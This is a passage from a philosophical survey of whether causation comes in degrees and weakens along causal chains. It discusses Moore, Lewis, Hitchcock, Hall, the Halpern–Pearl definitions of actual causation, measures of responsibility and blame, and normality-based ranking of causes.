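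As in the case of the two gun suppliers, the objection assumes that praise and blame are proportionate to causal contribution, a principle philosophers call Proportionality. Someone who thinks praise depends only on effort and intention can reject this principle and keep degrees of causation. Demirtas also points out that the strongest teenager is more of a cause only on some measures. The teenagers are all equal when measured by closeness to necessity, since each was needed. Someone who accepts Proportionality might also insist that the strongest teenager did more of the saving and does deserve more praise.

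Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, shows that Proportionality is hard to apply even for someone who accepts it. Two assassins who don't know about each other shoot the same victim. In one case, either bullet alone would have killed the victim. In the other, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit. The assassins do the same thing with the same intentions in both cases. Is each assassin more responsible for the death in the first case than in the second, less responsible, or equally responsible?

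If causing an effect means producing it, each assassin seems fully responsible for the ordinary victim's death and only partly responsible for the hardy victim's. If it means that the effect would not have happened otherwise, each assassin seems more responsible for the hardy victim's death, since either could have prevented it by not shooting. Bernstein concludes that it is indeterminate which of these causal relations Proportionality refers to. On either account, responsibility depends partly on luck, because the assassins have no control over how hardy the victim is.

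Bernstein also argues that no leading theory of causation measures contributions in a way that fits our moral judgements. Suppose a weapon launches only if two soldiers each press a button, and one of them presses hers by dancing on it. She transfers more energy than the other soldier, but she isn't more of a cause of the launch in any sense that matters morally.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, defend Proportionality and argue that it favours closeness to sufficiency. Suppose ten units of a chemical are just enough to wipe out a species of fish in a river, and one company dumps nine units and another dumps one. The company that dumped nine units seems more responsible. Closeness to sufficiency explains this, but closeness to necessity doesn't, because both companies were necessary. If Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs are right, each assassin contributes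 more to the death of the ordinary victim, at least in the sense relevant to responsibility. But Baron and colleagues could explain this as they do the lake case, by saying that the larger polluter is responsible for more of the chemical.

### Near and distant causes

The arguments for degrees of causation support attenuation less than they support degrees in general. Goh's earlier paper mentions a 1986 American case in which the court divided liability for workers' asbestosis among manufacturers according to how much each one's products contributed. Like most of Moore's legal evidence, the case supports degrees of influence but not attenuation.

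Chen gives an example that does involve distance. A building company digs without permission and cuts a power cable. The blackout reaches a hospital, the hospital's badly maintained generator fails to start, and a patient dies when the life-support equipment stops working. Chen thinks most people would call the equipment failure more of a cause of the death than the digging. That seems plausible, but the hospital's neglect was a separate contribution that the company did nothing to bring about. Dilution or blame could therefore explain the judgement without any loss of causation along the chain.

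Dilution has its own difficulty. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs argue that a company which dumps enough chemical to kill all the fish contributes no less because other companies also dump enough. Otherwise, wrongdoers could reduce their responsibility by inviting others to join in. Moore can reply that, unlike the other companies' dumping, the events after Caesar's crossing were needed to produce the effect and didn't merely duplicate what Caesar had done. If so, we have to know whether independent contributors were needed for the effect, as well as how many there were.

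The replacement strategy works less well for distance than for pollution. Releasing more poison is obviously worse, so the amount of poison can explain why X is more culpable than Z. The number of events between an act and a harm has no such obvious importance. If a court reduced someone's liability because there were twelve events instead of three, we would want to know why that mattered. Moore's answer is that more events mean less causation, so degrees of causation help explain why the number of events would matter. But because that number has no obvious importance on its own, it is also harder to believe that judgements about responsibility follow it in the first place.

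Sartorio's conflict between necessity and sufficiency can also arise along a chain. Suppose an organiser with unique knowledge of a victim's movements plans a murder and hires one of several available gunmen. The organiser comes closer to being necessary for the death, but the gunman's shot comes closer to being sufficient. If distance is also a criterion, some cases will require weighing all three. Someone who holds that degrees of causation can be incommensurable can say that some near and distant causes can't be ranked overall. Moore can't easily say this if he wants courts to place every cause on one scale.

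A theory that implies that causation comes in degrees may even count against attenuation. In a paper on Lewis, Goh argues that in a chain of two links, the degree to which the first event causes the last depends on the weaker link. In one example, a recruit presses a button that signals a gunman to shoot a prisoner. If the recruit hadn't pressed it, a colonel would have shot the prisoner at the same moment. The link from the button to the gunman's shot is weak, because the shot depends only on whether the recruit presses the button. The link from the shot to the death is strong, because different shots would have killed the prisoner in different ways.

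Now suppose the gunman can choose among many rifles that kill in different ways. This strengthens the strong link, but pressing the signal button doesn't seem any more of a cause of the death. Suppose instead that the recruit has another button that would stop the gunman from firing. This strengthens the weak link, and Goh thinks pressing the signal button now seems more of a cause.

These are delicate judgements, and Goh draws a conclusion only about chains of two links. But if the weakest link also determined the degree of causation in longer chains, the first event in a chain of ten equally strong links would be as much a cause of the last as if a single such link connected them. Distant causes might still tend to be weaker, but only because a longer chain is more likely to contain a weak link.

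## Weakening compared with failures of transitivity

A weak causal link is still a causal link, but in some chains each event seems to cause the next while the first is not a cause of the last at all. Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, describes two kinds of example. In one kind, the first event is too far from the last. A man's birth leads, through many steps, to his smashing a bottle with a rock, but few people would say his birth caused the smash. In the other kind, the chain may have only two links, and the first event is not a cause of the last because of how the events are related. Moore's claim that causation weakens concerns only the first kind.

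### Lewis's definition

Both kinds raise problems for the best-known binary theory of causation, which David Lewis (1973) proposed in *Causation*. When one event passes the but-for test as a cause of a separate event, Lewis says that the second causally depends on the first. A causal chain is a finite series of events in which each event after the first causally depends on the one before it. On his theory, one event is a cause of another if a causal chain leads from the first to the second.

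This definition makes causation transitive. If one chain leads from A to B and another from B to C, joining them gives a chain from A to C, however long that chain is.

Lewis needed chains because the but-for test gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same effect. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, gives the example of a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor waits to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died anyway, so the death does not depend on the trainee's shot, but it does depend on the trainee's bullet being in the air a moment later. If the bullet had vanished in flight, the trainee would still have fired, the supervisor would have held back, and the victim would have lived. The bullet's flight depends on the shot, so the shot is a cause of the death.

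Lewis meant to define what it is to be one of the causes of an event, however unimportant, and set aside the question of why people single out one of them as "the" cause. On this approach, the man's birth is a cause of the smashed bottle, and saying so sounds odd only because nobody would bother to mention it. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* quotes a passage in which Hall similarly counts the Big Bang among the causes of today's snowfall. He thinks that anyone who objects is confusing being a cause with being a cause worth mentioning. This explains why people are reluctant to call remote events causes even if causation does not weaken along the chain.

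### The boulder and the hiker

The same reply doesn't work for the second kind of example. In a case that Hitchcock takes from an early draft of Hall's, a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker. The hiker sees it and ducks, the boulder passes just overhead, and the hiker survives. Lewis's definition implies that the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive:

1. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, so the fall caused the ducking.
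2. With the boulder on its way, the hiker would have died without ducking, so the ducking caused the survival.
3. Causation is transitive, so the fall caused the survival.

The conclusion seems false even though the fall is the most striking event in the story and nearly killed the hiker. The table shows why the fall fails the but-for test.

| Boulder | Hiker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Ducks | Survives (what happened) |
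| Doesn't fall | Doesn't duck | Survives |
| Falls | Doesn't duck | Dies |

Hitchcock concludes that causation is not transitive. He uses active routes in place of Lewis's chains. A route from one event to another is active if the second depends on the first when we hold everything on the other routes as it actually was. In the assassin case, one route runs straight from the trainee to the victim and another runs through the supervisor. If we hold fixed that the supervisor didn't fire, the victim would have lived without the trainee's shot, so the direct route is active. Hitchcock can therefore call the shot a cause without assuming transitivity, which removes one of the main reasons for assuming it.

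The boulder's fall also affects the hiker by two routes. It threatens his life directly, and it makes him duck. If we hold the ducking fixed, the hiker survives whether or not the boulder falls, so the direct route is inactive. The route through the ducking is inactive too, because the model has no event on the direct route to hold fixed, and without the fall the hiker survives.

A more detailed model gives a different result. Suppose we add a variable for whether the boulder is one metre from the hiker's head, when it is too late to duck. We can now hold the boulder there and ask what would have happened if it had never fallen. The hiker would have had no warning, would not have ducked and would have died. The route through the ducking is now active, so the fall counts as a cause of the survival. Hitchcock replies that a model should leave out possibilities too far-fetched to take seriously,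 such as a boulder that appears in mid-air. The rule is sensible, but it makes the answer depend partly on which possibilities people take seriously. That would trouble Moore, who wants causation to be independent of what anyone thinks.

### Hall's price

Hall (2000), in *Causation and the Price of Transitivity*, defends transitivity, which he says "seems to many a bedrock datum". To keep it, he gives up the idea that causation, in its central sense, has any deep connection with what would have happened otherwise. Unwin (2010), in *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation*, quotes Hall as saying that keeping transitivity is well worth this loss.

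Hall can then reject the second step of the boulder argument. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking only because the ducking stopped the boulder from preventing it, which philosophers call double prevention. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall distinguishes dependence from production, in which one event brings another about, and holds that only production is transitive. If the ducking didn't produce the survival, no chain of production runs from the boulder's fall to the survival, so the story isn't a counterexample to the transitivity of production.

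Where a gun's trigger works by moving a catch away from the hammer, firing the gun is double prevention too, so Hall's reasoning seems to imply that a gunman doesn't produce the victim's death. *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow 2023) offers a narrower view, on which double prevention fails to be causation only where someone blocks a threat before it has begun to prevent anything. The ducking blocks the boulder in this way, whereas the catch was already holding the hammer when the gunman pulled the trigger. The gunman could then be a cause of the death even if the boulder is not a cause of the survival.

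### When a cause of a cause is a cause

If Hitchcock is right, we need to know when we can safely infer that a cause of a cause is a cause. In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern gives two sets of sufficient conditions. He considers only but-for causes, and asks when a but-for cause of a but-for cause is itself a but-for cause of the final effect.

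The first set relies on default values, meaning what happens if nobody does anything. When a billiards player hits ball A into ball B, the default is for both balls to stay still. If the player doesn't shoot, A stays still, and if A stays still as well, so does B. Since B did in fact move, the shot caused it to move. In general, the inference is safe if:

- leaving the first variable at its default leaves the second at its default;
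- leaving both of them at their defaults leaves the third at its default;
- the third was not in fact at its default.

The boulder case fails these conditions. The obvious default for a hiker is to stay alive, and the hiker did stay alive.

The second set of conditions doesn't need defaults. The middle variable must lie on every path from the first to the last, and each possible value of the middle variable must be obtainable by changing the first. Halpern's example is a student whose A+ gets her into Cornell University, which leads her to move to Ithaca. The A+ caused the move, because her grade affects where she lives only through which university admits her, and different grades would have sent her to each of the other universities in the story.

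The boulder case fails this test because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. The requirement about changes rules out a different counterexample, from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A dog bites a bomber's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb goes off. The bite changed which hand he used, but the explosion depended on whether he pressed the detonator at all, and he would have pressed it whether or not the dog bit him.

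Halpern thinks that people believe in transitivity because everyday cases usually meet such conditions, although he bases this mainly on introspection and informally asking colleagues. Unwin thinks that failures are much more common. Suppose Ann says something to Ben while Cara, in the same room, says something to Dan, and both men reply. Each remark helps cause the vibration of the air, and the vibration helps cause each reply. If causation were transitive, Ann's remark would therefore be a cause of Dan's reply. One response, based on a proposal by L. A. Paul, is that causes are aspects of events rather than whole events, so only Cara's part of the vibration causes Dan's reply. Unwin objects that these aspects would have to be extremely narrow, and that this creates new problems.

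None of Halpern's conditions limits the length of a chain. In a line of fifty dominoes, each one stays up if the one before it does. Applying his first result repeatedly along the line shows that the first domino's fall is a but-for cause of the fiftieth's. Moore could accept this and still call the first fall a very slight cause, because the result does not involve degrees of causation.

### Why the counterexamples don't support Moore

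The boulder's fall seems not to be a cause of the survival at all, and this is hard to explain as an extreme case of weakening because the chain has only two links. If causation lost a tenth of its strength at each link, the fall would still be a cause of the survival with a strength of 0.81, and it would rank above almost any remote cause in history on Moore's measure.

In Moore's examples, the effect depends on the first event. He allows that Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for the lost business, whereas the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Hitchcock calls a case ordinary if each event depends on the one before and the last also depends on the first, and he thinks most causation is like this. In a simple chain such as the line of dominoes, hardly anyone doubts that the first event is a cause of the last. One can therefore reject transitivity because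 of the boulder case and still hold that pushing the first domino is as much a cause of the last domino's fall as of the second's.

Broadbent thinks a single explanation covers both short and long chains. He proposes that one event causes another only if the first would not have happened had the second not happened. If the hiker had died, the boulder would still have fallen, since otherwise nothing would have killed him. So the fall did not cause the survival. The longer the chain, the more likely it is that some event in it would have come about in another way, and then the condition may fail between the first event and the last. An old rhyme traces the loss of a kingdom to a missing horseshoe nail. Broadbent thinks we find it persuasive because, in the rhyme, there is no other way for each loss to happen.

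This proposal reaches Moore's verdict on Caesar without assuming that causation weakens. If you had kept your business, it would probably have been because nobody broke the contract, not because Caesar stayed north of the Rubicon. By Broadbent's test, the crossing was therefore not a cause of the loss. The test is controversial because it relies on claims about what would have been different earlier if something later had been different, and Lewis thought that such claims are usually false. Even if Broadbent is right, a long chain only gives us more reason to doubt that the first event was a cause, and doesn't make that event less of a cause.

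### A threshold on a graded scale

Weakening can still make transitivity fail if an event needs a minimum amount of causation to count as a cause. Suppose, for illustration, that an event's grade as a cause is 0.9ⁿ after n links, and that it counts as a cause only if its grade is at least 0.5.

| Links | Grade | Counts as a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.48 | No |

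In a line of dominoes, the fall of the first is then a cause of the fall of the seventh, six links later. The fall of the seventh is a cause of the fall of the eighth, but the fall of the first is not. Nothing unusual happens at any link. "Near" works the same way, since each house on a long street is near the next one but the first is not near the last.

This failure has a different source from the one in the boulder case. If we lower the threshold to 0.4, eight links pass (0.43), so the first domino counts as a cause of the eighth one's fall. Changing a threshold doesn't explain the boulder case, where two routes cancel out. The eighth domino's fall also depends on the first's, so the higher threshold excludes a cause that passes the but-for test.

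The example depends on the threshold. If any grade above zero is enough to make one event a cause of another, the first event in every such chain is a cause of the last, because 0.9ⁿ never reaches zero.

It is hard to see why the threshold should be 0.5 rather than 0.4, or why the small difference between 0.53 and 0.48 should separate causes from non-causes. Moore could reasonably reply that the threshold is vague, so there is no definite answer around six or seven links. But vagueness is not evidence that causation has degrees. Lewis's all-or-nothing relation is also vague, because it depends on how similar other possible situations are to the actual one. He accepted that "the vagueness of similarity does infect causation".

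Beebee's name for Moore's claim, "limited transitivity", suggests that causation itself stops at some point along a chain. Moore sometimes writes as if it does, as when he says that the size of Caesar's contribution "disqualifies Caesar's act as a cause". But in explaining the streetcar case, Beebee places Moore's vague boundary between factors close enough to be proximate causes and those too far away "for legal purposes". If that is the only boundary, the driver's speeding was a slight cause of the injury that doesn't count legally. Moore could then agree with Lewis that Caesar's crossing was a cause of the lost business, adding only that it was a very small one.

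The legal reading fits better with Moore's view that proximate causes differ from other causes only in degree. It also lets him avoid saying that an act necessary for a death was not a cause of it just because the chain had seven links instead of six. But the scale alone would not determine where courts should draw the line, so judges might still draw it for reasons of policy.

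## What all-or-nothing formal definitions say about a chain

Lewis's definition makes every event in a causal chain a cause of the last one. The Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't mention chains or assume transitivity, so it could in principle count a near event as a cause but not a distant one. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls the Halpern–Pearl definition the most influential account of actual causation and notes that many later proposals keep two of its three conditions.

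### The three conditions

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define what it is to be an actual cause within a particular structural-equation model. In words, an event, or several events taken together, caused an effect if:

1. The event and the effect both happened.
2. Without the event, the effect would not have happened, at least if we hold certain other things fixed.
3. Nothing in the cause is superfluous.

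The third condition matters only when the proposed cause consists of several events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) points out that without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The second condition is the but-for test, but it permits holding other things fixed. The definition has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015, which differ in how much they permit.

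The 2015 version, which Halpern calls the modified definition, is the easiest to write in symbols. Let M be the model and u the context, meaning the values of the factors outside the model. "(M, u) ⊨ φ" means that φ is true in that model and context, "¬φ" means that φ is false, and "[X ← x′] φ" means that φ would be true if an intervention gave X the value x′. X can be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if:

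- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: there is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and a setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: no smaller set of the variables in X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. The alternative situation in AC2, in which neither the cause nor the effect occurs, is the witness that X = x is a cause.

The original version lets us give the variables in W values that they did not actually have. It divides the model's variables into two groups: Z, which includes X and can be thought of as the path from cause to effect, and W, which contains the rest. AC2 then has two parts:

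- AC2(a): for some x′ and w, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC2(b): for the same w, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values.

Part (a) is the same as before, except that w can now be any values. Part (b) limits this freedom by requiring the effect to happen when the cause does, even after we change W and reset any of the events on the path to their actual values.

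A standard example shows why part (b) is necessary. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The original version counts Suzy's throw as a cause because, if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw. Without part (b), the same reasoning would make Billy's throw a cause. Part (b) prevents this because Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw but keep the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

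The modified version handles the case without part (b). If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. No actual fact we could hold fixed would make the breaking depend on Billy's throw.

The 2005 version tightened part (b) because of a further example. One person loads a gun that nobody fires, while someone else loads and fires another gun and kills a prisoner. Loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death under the original version, but not under the 2005 and 2015 versions. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) adopts the 2015 version, partly for its clarity and partly because checking whether something is a cause takes less computation.

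### A fire with two sufficient causes

The versions also differ on the forest fire in which either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, so that F = max(L, ML). The original version sets ML to 0, as if the arsonist had dropped no match. There is then a fire if L is 1 and no fire if L is 0, so the lightning is a cause. The same argument shows that the match is a cause.

The modified version doesn't allow this, because the arsonist did drop the match. If we hold ML at 1, the forest burns with or without the lightning, so the lightning alone is not a cause. Setting both L and ML to 0 prevents the fire, but changing only one of them doesn't, so the lightning and the match together are the cause. Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause", and he thinks people often mean such a part when they call something a cause. The label usefully distinguishes this fire from one that needed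 both the lightning and the match, where each is a cause by itself.

The result depends on which variables the model includes. If we add variables recording whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone, or both, we can hold fixed the fact that it didn't start from the match alone. Then there is no fire without the lightning, so the lightning becomes a cause in its own right.

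### A plain chain

The versions agree on a plain chain. For example, a chain might have four events, A, B, C and D, where each event after A happens if and only if the one before it does. The equations are B = A, C = B and D = C, and the context sets A to 1.

| Intervention | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

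D does not happen in any of the last three rows, so A, B and C each pass the but-for test as causes of D. Halpern proves that any single event that passes this test is a cause under all three versions of the definition. A, B and C are therefore all causes of D, and the definition does not rank them.

Holding other variables fixed can't stop A from counting as a cause of D, because AC2 requires only one witness, and we get one by removing A and holding nothing fixed. A is therefore a cause even though D still happens if we remove A but hold C at 1.

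Adding ten more events between C and D, each copying the one before, puts A thirteen links from D instead of three. Setting A to 0 still sets everything after it to 0, so A is still a cause of D, and so are the twelve events in between. If A lost a tenth of its remaining strength at each link, the extra events would reduce its strength from 0.73 to 0.25. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, they make no difference, however many there are.

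Some binary definitions do distinguish between the events in a chain. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009) proposes a related definition for explaining the answers to database queries, and it allows only a model's inputs to be causes. In the plain chain, only A can then be a cause of D. This suits a database, where people want to trace an answer back to the original entries, but it reverses Moore's ranking.

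### Eleven votes to none

Someone might expect a definition with degrees to rank the events in the chain. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds degrees to the Halpern–Pearl definition because that definition can't distinguish a narrow election win from a landslide. If Mr B beats Mr G 11–0, each of his eleven voters is a cause of the victory, and if he wins 6–5, each of his six voters is too. But each voter seems less responsible in the landslide.

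Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility for an effect as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes we have to make before the effect depends on the event. In the 6–5 win, the result already depends on each winning vote, so k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 win, five other people have to switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. Chockler and Halpern don't intend this as a measure of moral responsibility, since it leaves out what people intended and what else they could have done.

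In the plain chain, D depends on A, B and C without any changes, so k is 0 and each of those three events has a degree of 1. The same holds for all thirteen earlier events in the longer chain. Causation can therefore have degrees, on a well-defined measure, without weakening as the chain grows.

The degree can still fall along a chain if other causes join it. Suppose a new event joins at every link. In one kind of chain, the next event requires both the previous event and the new one. In another, either is enough.

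| Chain leading to D | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing joins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A necessary co-cause joins at each link | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A backup joins at each link | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the last row, D depends on C once we remove one backup, but on A only once we remove all three. The backups produce this apparent attenuation. Without them, the values would all be 1.

Even this decline doesn't help Moore with the Caesar example. If crossing the Rubicon was necessary for your lost business, as Moore allows it may have been, its degree of responsibility is 1, however many necessary events came afterwards. That is the maximum, so the breach of contract can't have a higher degree.

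Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs object that the measure gives every necessary cause the highest value. In their river example, both companies score 1, although one dumps nine times as much as the other. They prefer to measure closeness to sufficiency, which gives the two companies different scores. But it gives A, B and C in a plain chain the same score, because each is sufficient for D in the circumstances.

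### Holding things fixed, and being unsure

Chockler and Halpern count only the variables whose values we have to change. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) adapt the measure to the modified definition. The degree becomes 1/k, where k is the number of events in the smallest suitable cause plus the number of variables we have to hold fixed. Each voter in the 11–0 win still has degree 1/6, because it takes six votes together to change the result. Each event in the plain chain still has degree 1, because it is a cause by itself and we hold nothing fixed.

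But the two forms can give different scores for a chain with a backup. In the trainee assassin case, the supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not. The victim's death depends on the trainee's shot only if we hold fixed that the supervisor didn't fire, so the shot scores 1/2 on the newer form. The bullet in flight scores 1, since by then the supervisor has already held back. On Chockler and Halpern's form, both score 1, because holding the supervisor's inaction fixed doesn't change what actually happened.

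Here a distant event does score lower than a nearer one in the same chain. But if we divide the bullet's flight into ten stages, every stage scores 1 and the shot still scores 1/2. The score changes only once, at the point where the supervisor decides not to fire, and lengthening the chain doesn't reduce it further.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect an act to have, given what they believe beforehand. It can fall with every link. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 if they consider all ten equally likely to have the live bullets.

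Suppose you push over the first of eleven dominoes, and you think each of the other ten has a 90 per cent chance of falling if the one before it falls. Your push's degree of responsibility is 1 if the last domino falls and 0 if it doesn't, so your degree of blame is the chance you give it of falling, about 0.35. As with foreseeability, this matches a loss of a tenth at each link, but here the loss comes from your uncertainty. If you were sure that all the dominoes would fall, your degree of blame would be 1 however long the line was.

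### Counting sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, measure contribution by counting how often an act is a necessary member of a set of acts sufficient for the outcome. For example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, although any two could have done it. There are three sufficient pairs, and each walker is a necessary member of two. Each walker therefore has two of the six memberships, which is a 1/3 share of the rescue.

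The shares depend on which sufficient sets we count. Suppose a committee adopts a proposal if the first member votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it. If we count only sets with no unnecessary members, the first member's vote belongs to one set and each other vote belongs to three. The first member, who has the most power, then gets a share of 1/13 and each of the others gets 3/13, which seems backwards. For each vote, Braham and van Hees therefore count every sufficient set that would stop being sufficient without that vote, even if the set also contains unnecessary votes. The first member then gets 11/23 and each of the others gets 3/23.

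This measure isn't designed for a chain like A, B, C, D, because its inputs are acts that people choose separately, and in the chain, whether B happens depends entirely on A. Braham and van Hees also assume that we already know which part of the chain is relevant. When we assess how much Smith's driving contributed to an accident, we can ignore the bad temper of Smith's partner at breakfast, even though it made Smith drive less carefully. Moore wants degrees of causation to explain why such remote causes matter less, but Braham and van Hees exclude them before measuring.

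We could apply the measure to the chain anyway. If we treat A, B and C as separate choices, only C affects D directly, so C gets a share of 1 and the others get 0. But this removes the links that made it a chain. If we keep the links, A, B and C are each enough for D, so each gets 1/3. In the longer chain, each of the thirteen earlier events gets 1/13. The shares fall only because they have to add up to 1, and they fall as much for the event right before D as for A.

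The measure works better for a chain of human choices. Suppose one person loads a gun and another fires it, and the victim would have lived if either had refused. The only sufficient set contains both acts, so each person's share is 1/2. If someone else also had to drive the gunman to the scene, each share would be 1/3. The order of the acts doesn't affect the shares, so the measure doesn't assign accomplices the lower contribution that Moore expects.

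(It does better than Chockler and Halpern's measure with the two companies. Braham and van Hees can treat each unit of chemical as a separate act, which gives the companies 9/10 and 1/10.)

### Ranking as a further step

Defenders of binary definitions can accept that some causes matter more than others. They can say that the definition identifies the events the effect depended on, and that ranking those events is a further step. *Graded Causation and Defaults* takes this approach, using normality for the ranking, and suggests that the same method would work for many other definitions. Braham and van Hees similarly hold that an act either is or isn't necessary in a particular sufficient set, but that it can be necessary in more or fewer of these sets.

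One advantage is that people who disagree about the ranking can still agree about which events were causes. Two lawyers might dispute whether loading the gun contributed less than firing it, while agreeing that the victim would have lived if either act had not happened. If they also disagree about which events were causes, Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, thinks the definition helps by moving the argument to which model better represents what happened.

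Woydt and colleagues point out that scoring responsibility and blame requires a full list of an effect's causes. They present an algorithm that provably finds all of them and show that it is practical for models with up to fifteen variables. In the rock-throwing example, it finds two causes of the broken bottle, Suzy's throw and her rock hitting the bottle. These are successive events in one chain, and the algorithm does not rank them.

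Moore could use the Halpern–Pearl definition to identify causes, then add attenuation as a second step. The equations show how many links separate A from D, so he could, for example, multiply A's initial strength by 0.9 for each link. The definition would contradict him only if he said that a sufficiently distant event is not a cause at all, even though the effect still depends on it. Similarly, a family tree shows that your great-grandmother is your ancestor, and someone who thinks she is less of an ancestor than your mother can count the generations.

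But generations are easier to count than events. We can describe the shooting in the earlier example with either three or twelve events between pulling the trigger and the death. If each event copies the one before, pulling the trigger is a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition on both descriptions. Under Moore's second step, its strength would be 0.66 on the shorter description, which has four links, and 0.25 on the longer one, which has thirteen. So for a plain chain, how finely we divide the events affects the added number but not the binary verdict.

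### Equal chains and unequal judgements

A critic could reply that the Halpern–Pearl definition is supposed to match ordinary judgements, and Demirtas argues that these often treat some causes as greater than others. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, only that it is useful, but he relies heavily on intuitions about examples to compare the three versions. If the judgement that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't is evidence about causation, the judgement that Caesar's crossing was a very minor cause seems to be evidence too.

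The two-step defence answers part of this. The definition determines whether an event is a cause, so a judgement about how much of a cause it is doesn't contradict it. But people also disagree with some of its yes-or-no verdicts. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a homeowner who goes away in hot, dry weather. Her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them, so the two factors have the same role in the equations. Yet some philosophers, including Moore, count the weather as a cause but not the neighbour's failure to water. Halpern (2008) considered cases where the definition conflicts with most people's intuitions and concluded, in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations".

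The same difficulty arises for chains. Suppose four dominoes fall in a row. Suppose also that a careless remark starts a quarrel, the quarrel leads a manager to resign, and the resignation bankrupts a company. If each event in the second chain would not have happened without the one before, the equations B = A, C = B and D = C describe both chains. Any definition that uses only the equations and what actually happened must then give the same result for both. But many people would readily say that the first domino made the last one fall, and would hesitate to say that the remark bankrupted the company.

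If so, the definition leaves out something that affects our judgements. Both chains have three links, so it can't be the number of links. Multiplying by 0.9 at each link would give the domino and the remark the same strength, so Moore would have to say that the remark started out weaker or that more independent causes joined its chain. Halpern and Hitchcock develop another possibility, that the remark led to bankruptcy only because of several unusual circumstances, whereas the dominoes needed nothing unusual to fall.

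## Grading causes by how normal the alternatives are

Pairs of cases like the dominoes and the remark raise what Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call the problem of isomorphism. They try to solve it by adding information about what is normal to the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. They use this information to exclude some events that the definition would count as causes, and to rank those that remain. They cite Moore's claim that causation weakens along a chain, and think their account can make sense of it.

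### Which alternatives count

Something can be normal because it usually happens, because it is characteristic of its kind (birds fly, though penguins don't), or because it conforms to a rule. The rule might be a moral principle, a law, a company's policy or the way an engine is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock think people move easily between these senses, and leave others to settle which should matter in a given case.

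They compare whole situations using a normality ordering, in which "s ⪰ t" means that situation s is at least as normal as situation t. As a rule of thumb, s is more normal than t if at least one variable has a more typical value in s and none has a less typical one. If each situation is more typical than the other in some respect, the two are usually incomparable, which is different from being equally normal.

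A witness is an alternative situation that shows an event to be a cause. Under the new rule, an event counts as a cause only if it has a witness s that is at least as normal as a, what actually happened (written s ⪰ a). The rule reflects a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people imagining how things might have gone differently tend to undo what was exceptional and leave the routine parts alone.

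The homeowner's dead flowers show how the rule works.

| Situation | Weather | Neighbour | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Hot | Doesn't water | Die |
| Witness for the weather | Cool | Doesn't water | Live |
| Witness for the neighbour's failure | Hot | Waters | Live |

Someone who thinks doing nothing is always more typical than acting will rank the last row as less normal than the first. The neighbour's failure then has no acceptable witness, so it isn't a cause, which is Moore's view of omissions. If the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, the last row is at least as normal as the first, so the failure is a cause. People who agree about the equations can therefore disagree about the causes if they disagree about what is normal.

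The same rule excludes oxygen as a cause of an ordinary fire, since a room without oxygen is much less normal than a room with a fire in it. Oxygen would count as a cause of a fire in a laboratory chamber that normally contains none.

When several events qualify as causes, Halpern and Hitchcock rank each by its best witness, meaning the most normal one it has. If the neighbour's watering would have been acceptable but cool weather would have been more normal, both the heat and the failure to water are causes, but the heat is more of a cause.

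### The match and the suicide

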